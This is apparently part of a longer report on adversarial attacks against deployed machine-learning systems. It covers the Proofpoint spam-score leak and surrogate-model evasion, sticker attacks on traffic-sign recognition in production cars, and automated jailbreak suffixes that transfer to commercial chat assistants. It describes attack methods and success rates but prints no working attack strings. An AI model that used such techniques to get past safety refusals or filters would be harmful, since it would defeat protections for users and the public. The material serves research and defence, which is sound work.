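Proofpoint sells email filtering to organisations. In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers, consultants at Silent Break Security, showed that its spam filter wrote scores into the emails it checked, where outsiders could collect them. They trained a surrogate model on the scores, used it to learn what raised or lowered a score, and then wrote malicious emails that the real filter rated more favourably. The attack later received an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the main public catalogue of software flaws, so it is a useful test of whether such a catalogue can handle flaws in machine-learning models.

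### Collecting the scores

Every email has a header, a block of technical information that mail programs usually hide. Proofpoint's filter added its scores to the header, mainly so that customers could see them in their other systems. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company's advisory on the attack, indicates how an outsider could get hold of them:

1. The attacker sends an email to a non-existent address at an organisation that uses the filter.
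2. The filter scores the email, adds the scores to its header and passes it to the organisation's own mail server.
3. The mail server finds no such mailbox and returns a bounce message that contains the header.
4. The attacker stores the email together with its scores.

An attacker can repeat this with emails of their own choosing. No employee sees them, because the mailboxes don't exist.

The header held several scores, so the researchers had to choose one to copy. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from a public catalogue of attacks on AI, they chose "mlxlogscore" because simple correlation showed it was related to the filter's other scores, including those for spam and phishing. It generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher numbers meaning safer emails.

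Their surrogate was a neural network that treated each email as a *bag of words*, recording its words but not their order. This is crude, but it makes the surrogate easy to study. The researchers could search it offline for the words that raised or lowered the score most, without sending Proofpoint's customers any more email. They then used the results to write emails for the live filter.

The method differs from the image attacks because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel. They have to add, remove or replace whole words, so a limit like 16/255 has no direct equivalent. The practical limit is that the email must still deceive its reader.

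PromptRiskDB and AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, both report that the emails got past the real system. Neither gives the number of emails tried, the share that got through or a comparison with the same emails before the changes. The attack evidently worked at least some of the time, but it has no published success rate to compare with those for the image services.

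### What a score gives away

A whole-number score from 1 to 999 can carry almost ten bits of information (log₂ 999 ≈ 9.96), while a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one. Real scores carry less than that maximum because they bunch together.

Suppose a filter blocks every email that scores below 500. An attacker starts with an email that scores 600 and adds one word at a time.

| Word added | Score | Verdict |
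|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | Delivered |
| A | 640 | Delivered |
| B | 597 | Delivered |
| C | 530 | Delivered |

The attacker learns from the scores of four emails that A helps, B hardly matters and C does a lot of harm. If they saw only the verdicts, they would learn nothing about how the words differ. If they started from an email nearer the limit, say at 505, C would get it blocked, but A and B would still look the same because the email would get through with either.

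Scores are also better training data than verdicts. A surrogate f trained on scores can minimise the sum of (f(x) − s)² over all emails x, where s is the filter's score for x, so each email shows how far off the surrogate was and in which direction. If the surrogate gives an email 900 and the filter gives it 520, the surrogate is 380 points too high, even though both scores lead to the same verdict.

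Attackers can copy a model from its verdicts alone, as Papernot and colleagues did with image classifiers, using only the labels the classifiers returned. But exact scores make copying easier, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical look at evasion attacks, attributes the Proofpoint attack to a leak of exact outputs from a model that outsiders could query freely.

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that contains the case record, suggests that vendors return fewer results and less precise numbers. If the imaginary filter rounded its scores to the nearest hundred, the effects of A and B would no longer show, but C would still lower the visible score from 600 to 500. An attacker could still find the effect of A by starting from an email that scored just below a rounding boundary, so rounding slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

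### From the talk to the CVE entry

The researchers presented their work at DerbyCon, a security conference, on 7 September 2019. In the abstract for their talk, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), they promised code for several uses of machine learning in red teaming (attacking a client's systems to test them) but did not mention Proofpoint, so the company could not have learned of the attack from the programme. They also published their code and the scored datasets in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), so anyone could then train a similar surrogate without sending any emails.

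MITRE, the organisation that maintains CVE, published the entry for the attack, CVE-2019-20634, on 30 March 2020. That was 205 days after the talk.

The public record does not show whether the researchers told Proofpoint before the talk. Proofpoint wrote its advisory in response to the CVE entry, and neither the advisory nor the researchers' introduction to their code mentions an earlier report. MITRE reserved the CVE number on the day it published the entry, which suggests that nobody had been holding the entry back while Proofpoint prepared a fix. Advance notice therefore looks unlikely, but the record doesn't rule out a private email in August 2019. Proofpoint's *Hall of fame* lists researchers who reported flaws, but only those who agreed to appear, so the absence of these researchers' names would prove little.

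Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, wrote that machine-learning researchers tended to publish attacks without warning, whereas most security communities expected researchers to notify vendors first. Two of the four authors worked at CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports. Pearce and Landers came from security, so if they did publish without warning, they were following the custom in machine learning.

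The entry rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or Low, on CVSS, the usual scale for severity. The formula adds a number for impact to a number for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and rounds up to one decimal place:

- Impact: 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22
- Total: 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7

The 0.22 stands for a low loss of confidentiality, and the 0.44 for an attack that is difficult to carry out. The raters recorded no loss of integrity, so the rating reflects the leaked scores but not the malicious emails that get past the filter. If they had recorded even a low loss of integrity, the rating would have been 4.8, which is Medium.

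Some evidence suggests that an earlier assessment was harsher. Proofpoint headed its own figure "Revised CVSS Score". CXSecurity's *Vulnerability CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a copy of the entry on another site, lists an easier attack and a partial loss of integrity, which gives a score of 6.4 on the older version of the scale. The copy at Vulners, another vulnerability database, gives 4.3 on that version and counts only a loss of confidentiality. It is unclear who asked for the change, if there was one.

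### How well Proofpoint's reply holds up

Proofpoint accepted that the attack affected every version of Email Protection, which contains the filter. It also accepted, in the codes attached to its severity score, that the report was confirmed, that working attack code existed and that the available fix was temporary. It disputed how much an attacker could achieve.

The researchers had copied one score from MLX, Proofpoint's spam engine. Proofpoint pointed out that this was an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that MLX played no part in detecting viruses or malware. Both points limit the damage, because an email with an improved interim score can still be quarantined, and a malicious attachment would still have to get past other scanners. But a surrogate doesn't need to predict the final decision exactly. If the interim score rises and falls with the final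 one, words that improve it will often help an email get through, and the researchers had chosen it for its correlation with the other scores. Malware scanners also won't stop a fraudulent email that contains no malware.

Proofpoint's best argument concerns a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which the "vast majority" of customers used alongside MLX. It updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient. An attacker who pooled scores from many mailboxes would be combining the outputs of many slightly different models, and the surrogate might fit none of them well. Proofpoint concluded that the engine was not susceptible to the attack, but it offered no test, and transfer doesn't require identical models. If the models for different recipients score most words similarly, an email tuned to the average could still do well on many of them. Customers who used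 only MLX didn't have this protection.

The company also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. How much this helps depends on what the updates change. A new rule against one spam campaign may not change how most ordinary words affect a score, in which case the surrogate would stay useful. If the updates changed the effect of many words at once, the surrogate would quickly go out of date, but an attacker who could still collect scores could train a new one. Scoring the same few hundred emails every day for a month would show how much the updates change the scores, but Proofpoint published no such figures.

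Proofpoint's two remedies address the leak itself. It recommended *recipient verification*, which rejects email to non-existent addresses before it reaches the customer's mail server, so no bounce message carries the scores back to the sender. This closes the route described in the advisory, but people with a real mailbox behind the filter may still be able to read the scores on their own incoming email. An attacker could already have such a mailbox, or could get one by becoming a customer.

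The other remedy was to stop adding the scores to the header. This is more thorough, but Proofpoint left it as an option for customers. The company said that removing the scores had no effect on the product's core functions. If that is true, it could have turned them off by default. An attacker with a mailbox could still have seen which emails arrived, but would have had only the filter's verdicts to learn from.

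### Which part was the flaw

MITRE's description covers the whole attack, from collecting the scores to writing emails that the filter scores favourably, but doesn't identify which step is the flaw. MITRE also left the weakness type blank, and other catalogues disagree on it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) files the vulnerability under CWE-697 (incorrect comparison), CXSecurity calls it improper input validation, and AVID classes it as an adversarial example.

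The model's predictability is a weak candidate for the flaw, because any useful filter treats similar emails alike and is therefore predictable to some extent. Another candidate is how customers configured their systems. Spring and colleagues note that a badly configured installation usually gets no CVE number, because the product itself may be sound. Configuration did decide whether bounce messages carried the scores to outsiders, but Proofpoint's product added the scores unless a customer changed its spam policies.

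The vulnerability was most plausibly the exposed scores. If Proofpoint had replaced the model but kept the header, an attacker could have collected new scores and trained a new surrogate. Removing the header would have cut off this source of training data without any change to the model. The severity rating also fits this reading, because it counts only a loss of confidentiality.

### Model flaws in the CVE system today

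In 2020, Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if a flaw in machine learning itself received a CVE number. They used a flaw that CERT/CC had already published a warning about, which lets an attacker cause arbitrary errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. They concluded that the flaw qualified for a CVE number under the rules of the time. But gradient descent has no vendor who could issue a patch, and some CERT/CC analysts thought the problem belonged in a list of general weaknesses. The severity scale was also a poor fit. The flaw's reasonable worst case scored 10.0 because it might crash a car, while the attack on Proofpoint scored 3.7.

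CVE practice has since moved towards the software around the model. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) from October 2025 describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive a CVE number. The working group behind it stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The draft concentrated on unsafe loading of model files and on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A CVE entry from February 2025, reproduced in CIRCL's vulnerability database, fits this pattern. It lists affected versions of GitLab, a platform for software developers, rather than a language model, for a prompt injection that could expose private content.

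NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this approach. The company argues that a CVE number should help users find and fix a particular weakness, whereas any model that people can query without limits is open to copying and adversarial inputs. It says copying almost always results from unrestricted queries or overly detailed outputs, which fits the Proofpoint case well. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for models deliberately corrupted during training, because users can identify and replace the corrupted file.

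The argument works for weaknesses that all models share, but it goes too far if it rules out every flaw in a particular model. CVE-2019-8760, which Spring and colleagues cite, was a flaw in one product, Apple's Face ID, and Apple fixed it by improving the machine-learning models.

Such entries are rare. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. It classed about 0.52% of them, or roughly 670, as adversarial attacks on AI, and another 1.05% as conventional flaws in the software and components used to build AI. The 0.52% is only a rough estimate, because wrongly including just one in 400 of the other entries would add more than 300 false cases.

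The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record a forum in July 2026 that drew more than 700 registrations, but its subject was the use of AI to find software flaws. Under the approach in the 2025 draft, Proofpoint's exposed scores would probably still get a CVE number, because they were a specific feature that the vendor could remove. A tester who showed only that an email or picture built on a surrogate fooled a product would find it harder to get one. Many organisations plan their repairs around CVE numbers, so a flaw without one may never reach the people who decide what to fix.

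## Traffic-sign recognition in production cars, 2019 to 2025

Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen to recognise traffic signs, which they then show to the driver on a display. An attacker has to put a printed sign or sticker by the road and hope it still works when a moving camera films it, because they can't send the system a doctored image file as they could with an online image-recognition service. Researchers have fooled production cars this way, but attacks meant to make a real sign disappear have mostly failed. Making a car report a sign that isn't there seems to be much easier.

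### Patterns that survive the drive

As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the camera's view and its angle changes. The light also changes through the day, and fine details vanish at a distance. Even minor changes like these can stop an adversarial image from working, and some researchers had concluded that physical attacks were not a realistic threat.

The usual remedy is *expectation over transformation*. Instead of altering the sign to mislead the surrogate in one fixed picture, the attacker simulates many views of it and looks for the altered sign x' that minimises

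the average of L(t(x'), y') over random changes t

Here y' is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and each t is a simulated change of distance, angle or brightness. Suppose one pattern misleads the surrogate 99% of the time from one view and 10% of the time from nine others, while a second pattern misleads it 60% of the time from all ten. The first averages about 19%, so the attacker would choose the second. The method resembles an ensemble attack, but it averages over views of the sign instead of surrogates. The average can be high even if the attack fails from a few views, which matters a great deal when the aim is to hide a sign.

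Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, used this method on speed-limit signs. They worked in the automotive security unit of Harman, a supplier of car electronics. As surrogates, they trained two networks on photographs of German speed-limit signs. They drew 32 new random views at every step, so a run of 3,000 steps covered 96,000 views. They altered the signs only in shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage.

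Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. A separate network classified the photographs. They kept about 100 signs that misled this network in more than 90% of the views from which it recognised the unaltered sign. They then chose by hand which of these to print, partly by how noticeable the changes were.

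The researchers set up the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert, drove a production car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded the recognition system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the signs worked, and those that did worked on almost every lap. Some made the car report the false speed limit the researchers had chosen. Others froze the recognition system for about a minute, an unexpected result that the researchers also counted as a success. They counted an attack as a failure if the car did not react to the sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response.

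The 40% applies only to signs that had survived two rounds of selection. Even if the researchers had printed all 100 shortlisted signs, 40 successes would be less than 3% of the original 1,500, although some of the rejected signs might have worked too. A patient attacker could select signs in the same way, so the 40% is a fair guide to what such an attacker might achieve with one car, but it can't be compared with the transfer rate of an unfiltered attack. Morgulis and colleagues don't say how many signs they printed or which car they drove, and their description of the field test doesn't mention any contact with the carmaker.

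### Four cars and thirty combinations

Over the next few years researchers published more attacks on traffic-sign recognition but rarely tried them on real cars. Two studies did, each with a single car model and a single attempt per attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a larger test, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who ran the image benchmark.)

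The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and called them C1 to C4. They then chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that use stickers to hide a sign from the recognition system. No other sticker attack on signs had already hidden a sign, in physical tests, from a model it was not built on. The researchers built each attack on two public object detectors: YOLO v5, which finds objects in one pass over the image, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

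None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. To check them, the team tested each one on the same surrogates and at the same distances as in the original papers. The success rates were 60.5% for RP2 (published as 63.5%), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%). The rebuilt attacks were therefore about as strong as the originals or stronger, at least on the surrogates. It is less clear that they transferred as well. When the team later tried their FTE on six other research detectors, it hid a stop sign in 35.7% of video frames on average, while the original paper had reported a transfer rate of 89.8%. The original paper used different detectors, but a weaker copy may partly explain why FTE did badly on the cars.

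The tests used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits. Testing these five functions with three attacks and two surrogates gave 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign that meant before the car reached it, and for a speed limit as the car passed, because these cars show a new limit only once it applies. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every pass.

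| Car and sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembers the sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from C2 on all three passes, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The average transfer rate in the three original papers was 51.6%.

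The published rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but was one of the two attacks that succeeded on C2. FTE had the highest rate and had already hidden signs from an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. The choice of surrogate mattered just as much. RP2 worked on C2 only when the team built it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they used YOLO v5. A tester who used only one attack and one surrogate could easily have concluded that C2 was safe.

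### How much the 6.67% can support

The 30 trials weren't independent, so two successes don't support the 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 21% that independent trials would give. Both successes came from C2's stop-sign recognition, and the team used each printed pattern on more than one car. A weakness in that function could produce several successes, and a badly made pattern could produce several failures. One of the five functions was vulnerable to at least one attack, which gives an interval of about 4% to 62%. Even this interval is valid only if the cars were a random sample, and the team used the ones it could borrow or rent.

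The 0% and 100% results for single combinations are less certain than they look, because each comes from only three passes. An attack that works on half of all passes still has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more passes would be unlikely to give a different result, because the three passes never varied, but three identical results are too few to show this. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate below 40%. Time limited the number of passes. Three passes with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car, and 30 passes would have taken at least ten hours, during which the daylight would have changed. Still, the result for C2's stop sign was the most important in the study, and a few extra passes for that sign alone would have added little time.

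The team also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure seems too high. To keep the tested cars anonymous, they counted all sales of five brands although they had tested only four. They also assumed that a brand's other models behave like the one they tested. If the untested brand were Toyota, the largest of the five, the share would fall to about 19%.

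### Cars that remember signs

The attacks did much worse on cars than on research models, and the team found a reason in how the cars handle a sign after detecting it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as though the sign were still there, keeping it in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. Ordinary object tracking, which carries a detection over from one video frame to the next, typically drops an object within three seconds.

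This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because a single detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store it. It makes faking a sign easier for the same reason. Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and the attack works with probability f at each. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole pass are

hiding: fᵐ

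appearing: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Over ten moments, a hiding attack must work every time, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of passes. An appearing attack has to work only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment lets it succeed on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of passes.

In practice, the moments aren't independent, because a camera captures nearly the same picture from one to the next. If the attack always worked at either all ten moments or none, the memory would leave the two rates at 90% and 10%. The true rates probably lie between these and the rates for independent moments.

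Earlier studies had mostly averaged success over frames or distances, which can obscure distances at which an attack fails. FTE, tested on the surrogate used to build it, had an average success rate of 47.5%. It hid a stop sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres and 74.5% at 25 to 30 metres, but only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. A car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly store this one midway through the approach. The team's formula, which lets f vary with distance, gives a success rate of 5.2% against such a car.

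The formula can reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version, and the team measured both on research detectors.

| SIB tested on | Hiding, average over frames | Appearing, average over frames | Hiding, estimate for a whole pass | Appearing, estimate for a whole pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own surrogate | 87.1% | 29.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Six other detectors | 38.9% | 31.7% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

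The estimated transfer rate for a whole pass averaged 12.6% across the three hiding attacks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the low rate they had measured on the cars.

Memory can't explain the results for C1 or C2, which weakens the agreement. C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six attacks. C2 did remember stop signs, but its stop-sign function was the only one that failed. The researchers say they don't know why C2 was so vulnerable. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer models.

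Speed is another problem, because the formula's estimates assume 25 to 35 mph but the team drove the cars at 5 mph. The number of moments is m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance over which the car can see the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car has about two moments at 30 mph and about 13 at 5 mph. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would then succeed on 79% of passes at 30 mph and 24% at 5 mph. So for the cars with a memory, the formula would have predicted an even lower success rate at 5 mph, and some of the 28 failed combinations might have worked at normal road speeds.

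### Signs that aren't there

The car tests by Wang and colleagues covered only hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested appearance attacks in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two researchers worked on both studies. The team used an image generator to make pictures that look like adverts or graffiti but that a surrogate detector classifies as a traffic sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

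Researchers drove two production cars past pictures meant to make the cars detect a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign. They made ten passes in each scenario, with the picture straight ahead or to one side, and moved the car away after each pass to clear its memory. One researcher watched the displays from the back seat. Overall, the false sign appeared 97% of the time.

This fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, though the attacks and test conditions differed too much for a direct comparison with the 6.67%. The pictures may also have worked partly because they looked like signs. When Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people, respondents judged that pictures made with this method contained a real sign 21% of the time, compared with 90% for actual signs. The account of the car tests doesn't mention driving past ordinary adverts, which would have shown how often the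 cars report false signs without any attack.

Two other recent physical tests used research models, so neither shows what a production car would do. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of RP2 stickers on a real 35 mph sign, which ordinary classifiers got right in 6 of 16 cases and specially trained ones in 12. The photographs were taken from at most 4.58 metres away, which is very close for a moving car. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers held an infrared display in front of real signs and photographed them from 5 to 20 metres away, again to test image classifiers.

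### From the display to the road

When an attack keeps a sign from appearing on the dashboard, the recognition system has failed, which is more than an error in one video frame but not yet a driving failure. The driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it, so the attack causes harm only if the driver relies on the display or the car acts on the system's output by itself.

Most of the researchers in the four-car study worked at UC Irvine. In its press release, UC Irvine (2025) went further, saying that stickers could confuse self-driving vehicles, "causing unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations". The team had watched the cars' displays but had not measured whether any car braked, sped up or ran a stop sign. The release also describes some vehicles detecting signs that did not exist, an effect the team had tested on research models but not on the cars.

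The researchers ran the tests in a rooftop car park, where no map lists a temporary sign, so the cars had to rely on their cameras. This isolated the camera system, but on a public road a car that also used map data might still have shown the right speed limit. The researchers found no evidence that the brands they tested combine camera and map data.

In a simulator, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs. Three versions of older attacks never made it stop. The researchers think the car recognised the older patterns only from close by, too late to affect its decision. So although one detection can be enough to put a false sign on the display, it has to come early for the car to act on it.

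### Testing safely and telling the manufacturers

A stickered sign that fools the tester's car could also fool someone else's. Wang and colleagues therefore tested on a car park rooftop with no other vehicles or people, placed the signs where nobody could see them from a public road and kept to the car park's 5 mph limit. Morgulis and colleagues could drive much faster because they had a test track.

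On a track, testers can check what the car does as well as what it displays. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving at about 20 mph at Mcity, a test facility. The testers put a dummy vehicle and a dummy child on moving platforms low enough for a car to drive over without damaging them. The Tesla passed all ten test cases. The test used no adversarial signs, but testers could use the same equipment to find out whether a car that misses a stop sign also fails to stop for a vehicle or pedestrian in its path.

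Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers of all four cars about their results. Under an agreement with the companies, they didn't say which cars they had tested. They instead published a list of five models, one each from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, and explained that one was a decoy. In their talk slides, they say the anonymity was meant to protect the affected manufacturer.

Withholding the cars' names makes an attack harder, because an attacker would have to work out which car to target. But it also means that owners of the car labelled C2 can't know that its stop-sign display may be unreliable, and other researchers can't check the result that most needs repeating. The team don't report whether C2's maker has fixed the problem.

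## Text attacks on chat assistants, 2023 to 2026

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write replies by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Vendors give these models extra training, called alignment, so that they refuse requests for harmful material. A text that gets a model to answer anyway is a *jailbreak*. At first people wrote jailbreaks by hand. In 2023 researchers showed that a computer could search for them on freely available models, and that many also worked on commercial assistants. A year later another team used a similar search to attack an assistant's user, making Mistral's Le Chat leak personal details from a conversation. Mistral stopped that leak within four days. Jailbreaks are much harder to fix, mainly because the reply itself is harmful.

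### Searching for a suffix

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues looked for a single suffix that would make a model comply with almost any harmful request. A suffix is text added after the request without changing the request's wording.

Text is harder to search than an image because a language model reads it as *tokens* (words or parts of words), and an attacker can't change a token by a small amount, just as with the words in the Proofpoint emails. The attacker can use the gradient only to find promising replacements, then has to try them on the surrogate. The search keeps the replacements that make a compliant answer more likely for many requests and on several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues' attack on Clarifai also used several surrogates.

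The attack needs no perturbation budget, which is a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Image researchers set one because an altered photograph of a dog is interesting only if people can still see the dog. An assistant should refuse a harmful request whatever text the user adds to it, so the attacker can add anything, including gibberish.

The surrogates came from Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The researchers built a suffix on the smaller Vicuna model using 25 requests, and it also worked on 98 of 100 new requests to that model. A suffix built and tested the same way on Meta's Llama 2 worked on 84 of 100. But a better fit to the surrogates did not always improve transfer. In one run on four surrogates, success against other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall. The ten-step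 image attacks on ResNet-50 had overfitted their surrogate in much the same way.

### Results on five commercial models

Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search.

| Model | Request alone | Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
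| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column gives the success rate for an attacker who can try four texts on each request: the three suffixes and a longer text that joins them. The longer text alone succeeded on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of requests to GPT-4, which often asked for clarification.

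PaLM 2's figures are not comparable with the others. The researchers set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give the same answer each time, but let PaLM 2 produce eight varying answers and counted a success if any of them complied. If the eight answers were independent, a 5.4% chance of compliance in each would produce the 36.1% in the table (1 − 0.946⁸ ≈ 0.36). Answers to the same request aren't independent, so the real chance per answer was probably higher. Even so, a user would have got a harmful answer on the first try less than 36.1% of the time.

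Some of GPT-4's 46.9% also had little to do with the search. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without any attack, and with 13.1% when the researchers just asked it to begin its answer agreeably. The paper also gives inconsistent totals. Its running text gives 53.6% for GPT-4 and 87.9% for GPT-3.5, while its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models. The differences hardly matter for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 they determine whether the attack worked on more than half of the requests, as the paper claims at one point.

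An attack counted as a success if the model made "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior", so a person sometimes had to decide whether a reply amounted to a refusal. The answer didn't have to be correct, so confident but useless instructions counted as a success even though they wouldn't help anyone do harm. The rates therefore measure how often the suffixes got past the models' refusals, and the danger to the public may be much smaller.

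Results from the fully automatic attack may also understate what a person could do with a suffix. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. In one published example, Claude 2 gave harmful content after a person had used an earlier exchange to set up the request. These results matter to a vendor, but they don't measure how well the suffix transfers on its own.

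Zou and colleagues suggest that a filter may have lowered their success against Claude by blocking some messages before they reached the model, but they also say that the filter ran in the chat interface and not in the API. They controlled how much the models' answers varied, which suggests that they obtained the rates in the table through APIs. If so, the filter can't explain why Claude 2 resisted so well, and an attacker using the ordinary chat page would have faced an additional obstacle that the table doesn't reflect.

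### Tests on more open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated this kind of test on 13 open models and found that suffixes, which they call "triggers", transferred inconsistently. Much of their disagreement with the 2023 paper is about the meaning of "universal". Zou and colleagues use it for a suffix that works on many requests, and treat transfer to other models as a separate property. Meade and colleagues take the claim to be that a suffix built on one model can jailbreak others. The 2023 results had already shown that this could fail, since the suffixes hardly worked on Claude 2. The replication is still a useful correction to the 2023 paper's statement that transfer was "pervasive", because a vendor or tester can't assume that a suffix found on one model will work on another.

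In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why adversarial suffixes transfer. For each of four open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 tests per model. Another language model judged the answers, and in a separate check it agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time.

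Their explanation depends on the *refusal direction*, which earlier researchers had found inside language models. While a model processes a text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers. The refusal direction v is the difference between two averages of these lists:

v = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

Adding v to the model's internal numbers makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting v makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones. Let a be the list for a harmful request and a' the list for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues define the suffix's *push* as

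a·v − a'·v

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the lists had only two entries and v were (3, 0). A request at (3, 2) would score 9. If a suffix moved it to (1, 3), the score would fall to 3, so the push would be 6. The suffix would also change the second entry, but that movement is at right angles to v and wouldn't affect the score.

Suffixes with a stronger push transferred better, and requests that scored low to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Changes at right angles to v mattered less, and their effect varied between models. Similarity in meaning between requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, although the researchers had expected suffixes to transfer more easily between similar requests. When the analysis also allowed for differences among individual requests and among individual suffixes, it explained 61% to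 79%. Some requests were easy to jailbreak with many suffixes, and some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

Ball and colleagues also used their findings to make existing attacks more successful, which is better evidence than the correlations alone. But calculating the push requires a model's internal numbers, which an outsider trying to predict transfer to a commercial assistant can't get.

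The four models are also small (1 billion to 13 billion parameters), and two date from 2023. The results help explain why some suffixes transfer and others don't, but they can't show how a current commercial assistant would respond. The 2023 success rates can't show this either, because the vendors have since replaced all five models in the table.

### Surrogates trained on a target's answers

Vicuna's developers trained it on answers from ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why their attack worked so well on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and image attacks are known to transfer more easily between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. Papernot and colleagues had to train their own surrogates on the target's answers, but Zou and colleagues could download Vicuna, which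 other developers had already trained that way for different reasons.

The explanation is plausible, but the results in the table only partly support it. The better Vicuna suffix worked about as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, although the researchers trace Vicuna's training data only to GPT-3.5. The two OpenAI models may resemble each other, which would weaken this objection. The suffix also worked on 31.7% of requests to Google's PaLM 2, though with eight answers to each. Adding the Guanaco models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, although the researchers mention no link between Guanaco and Claude.

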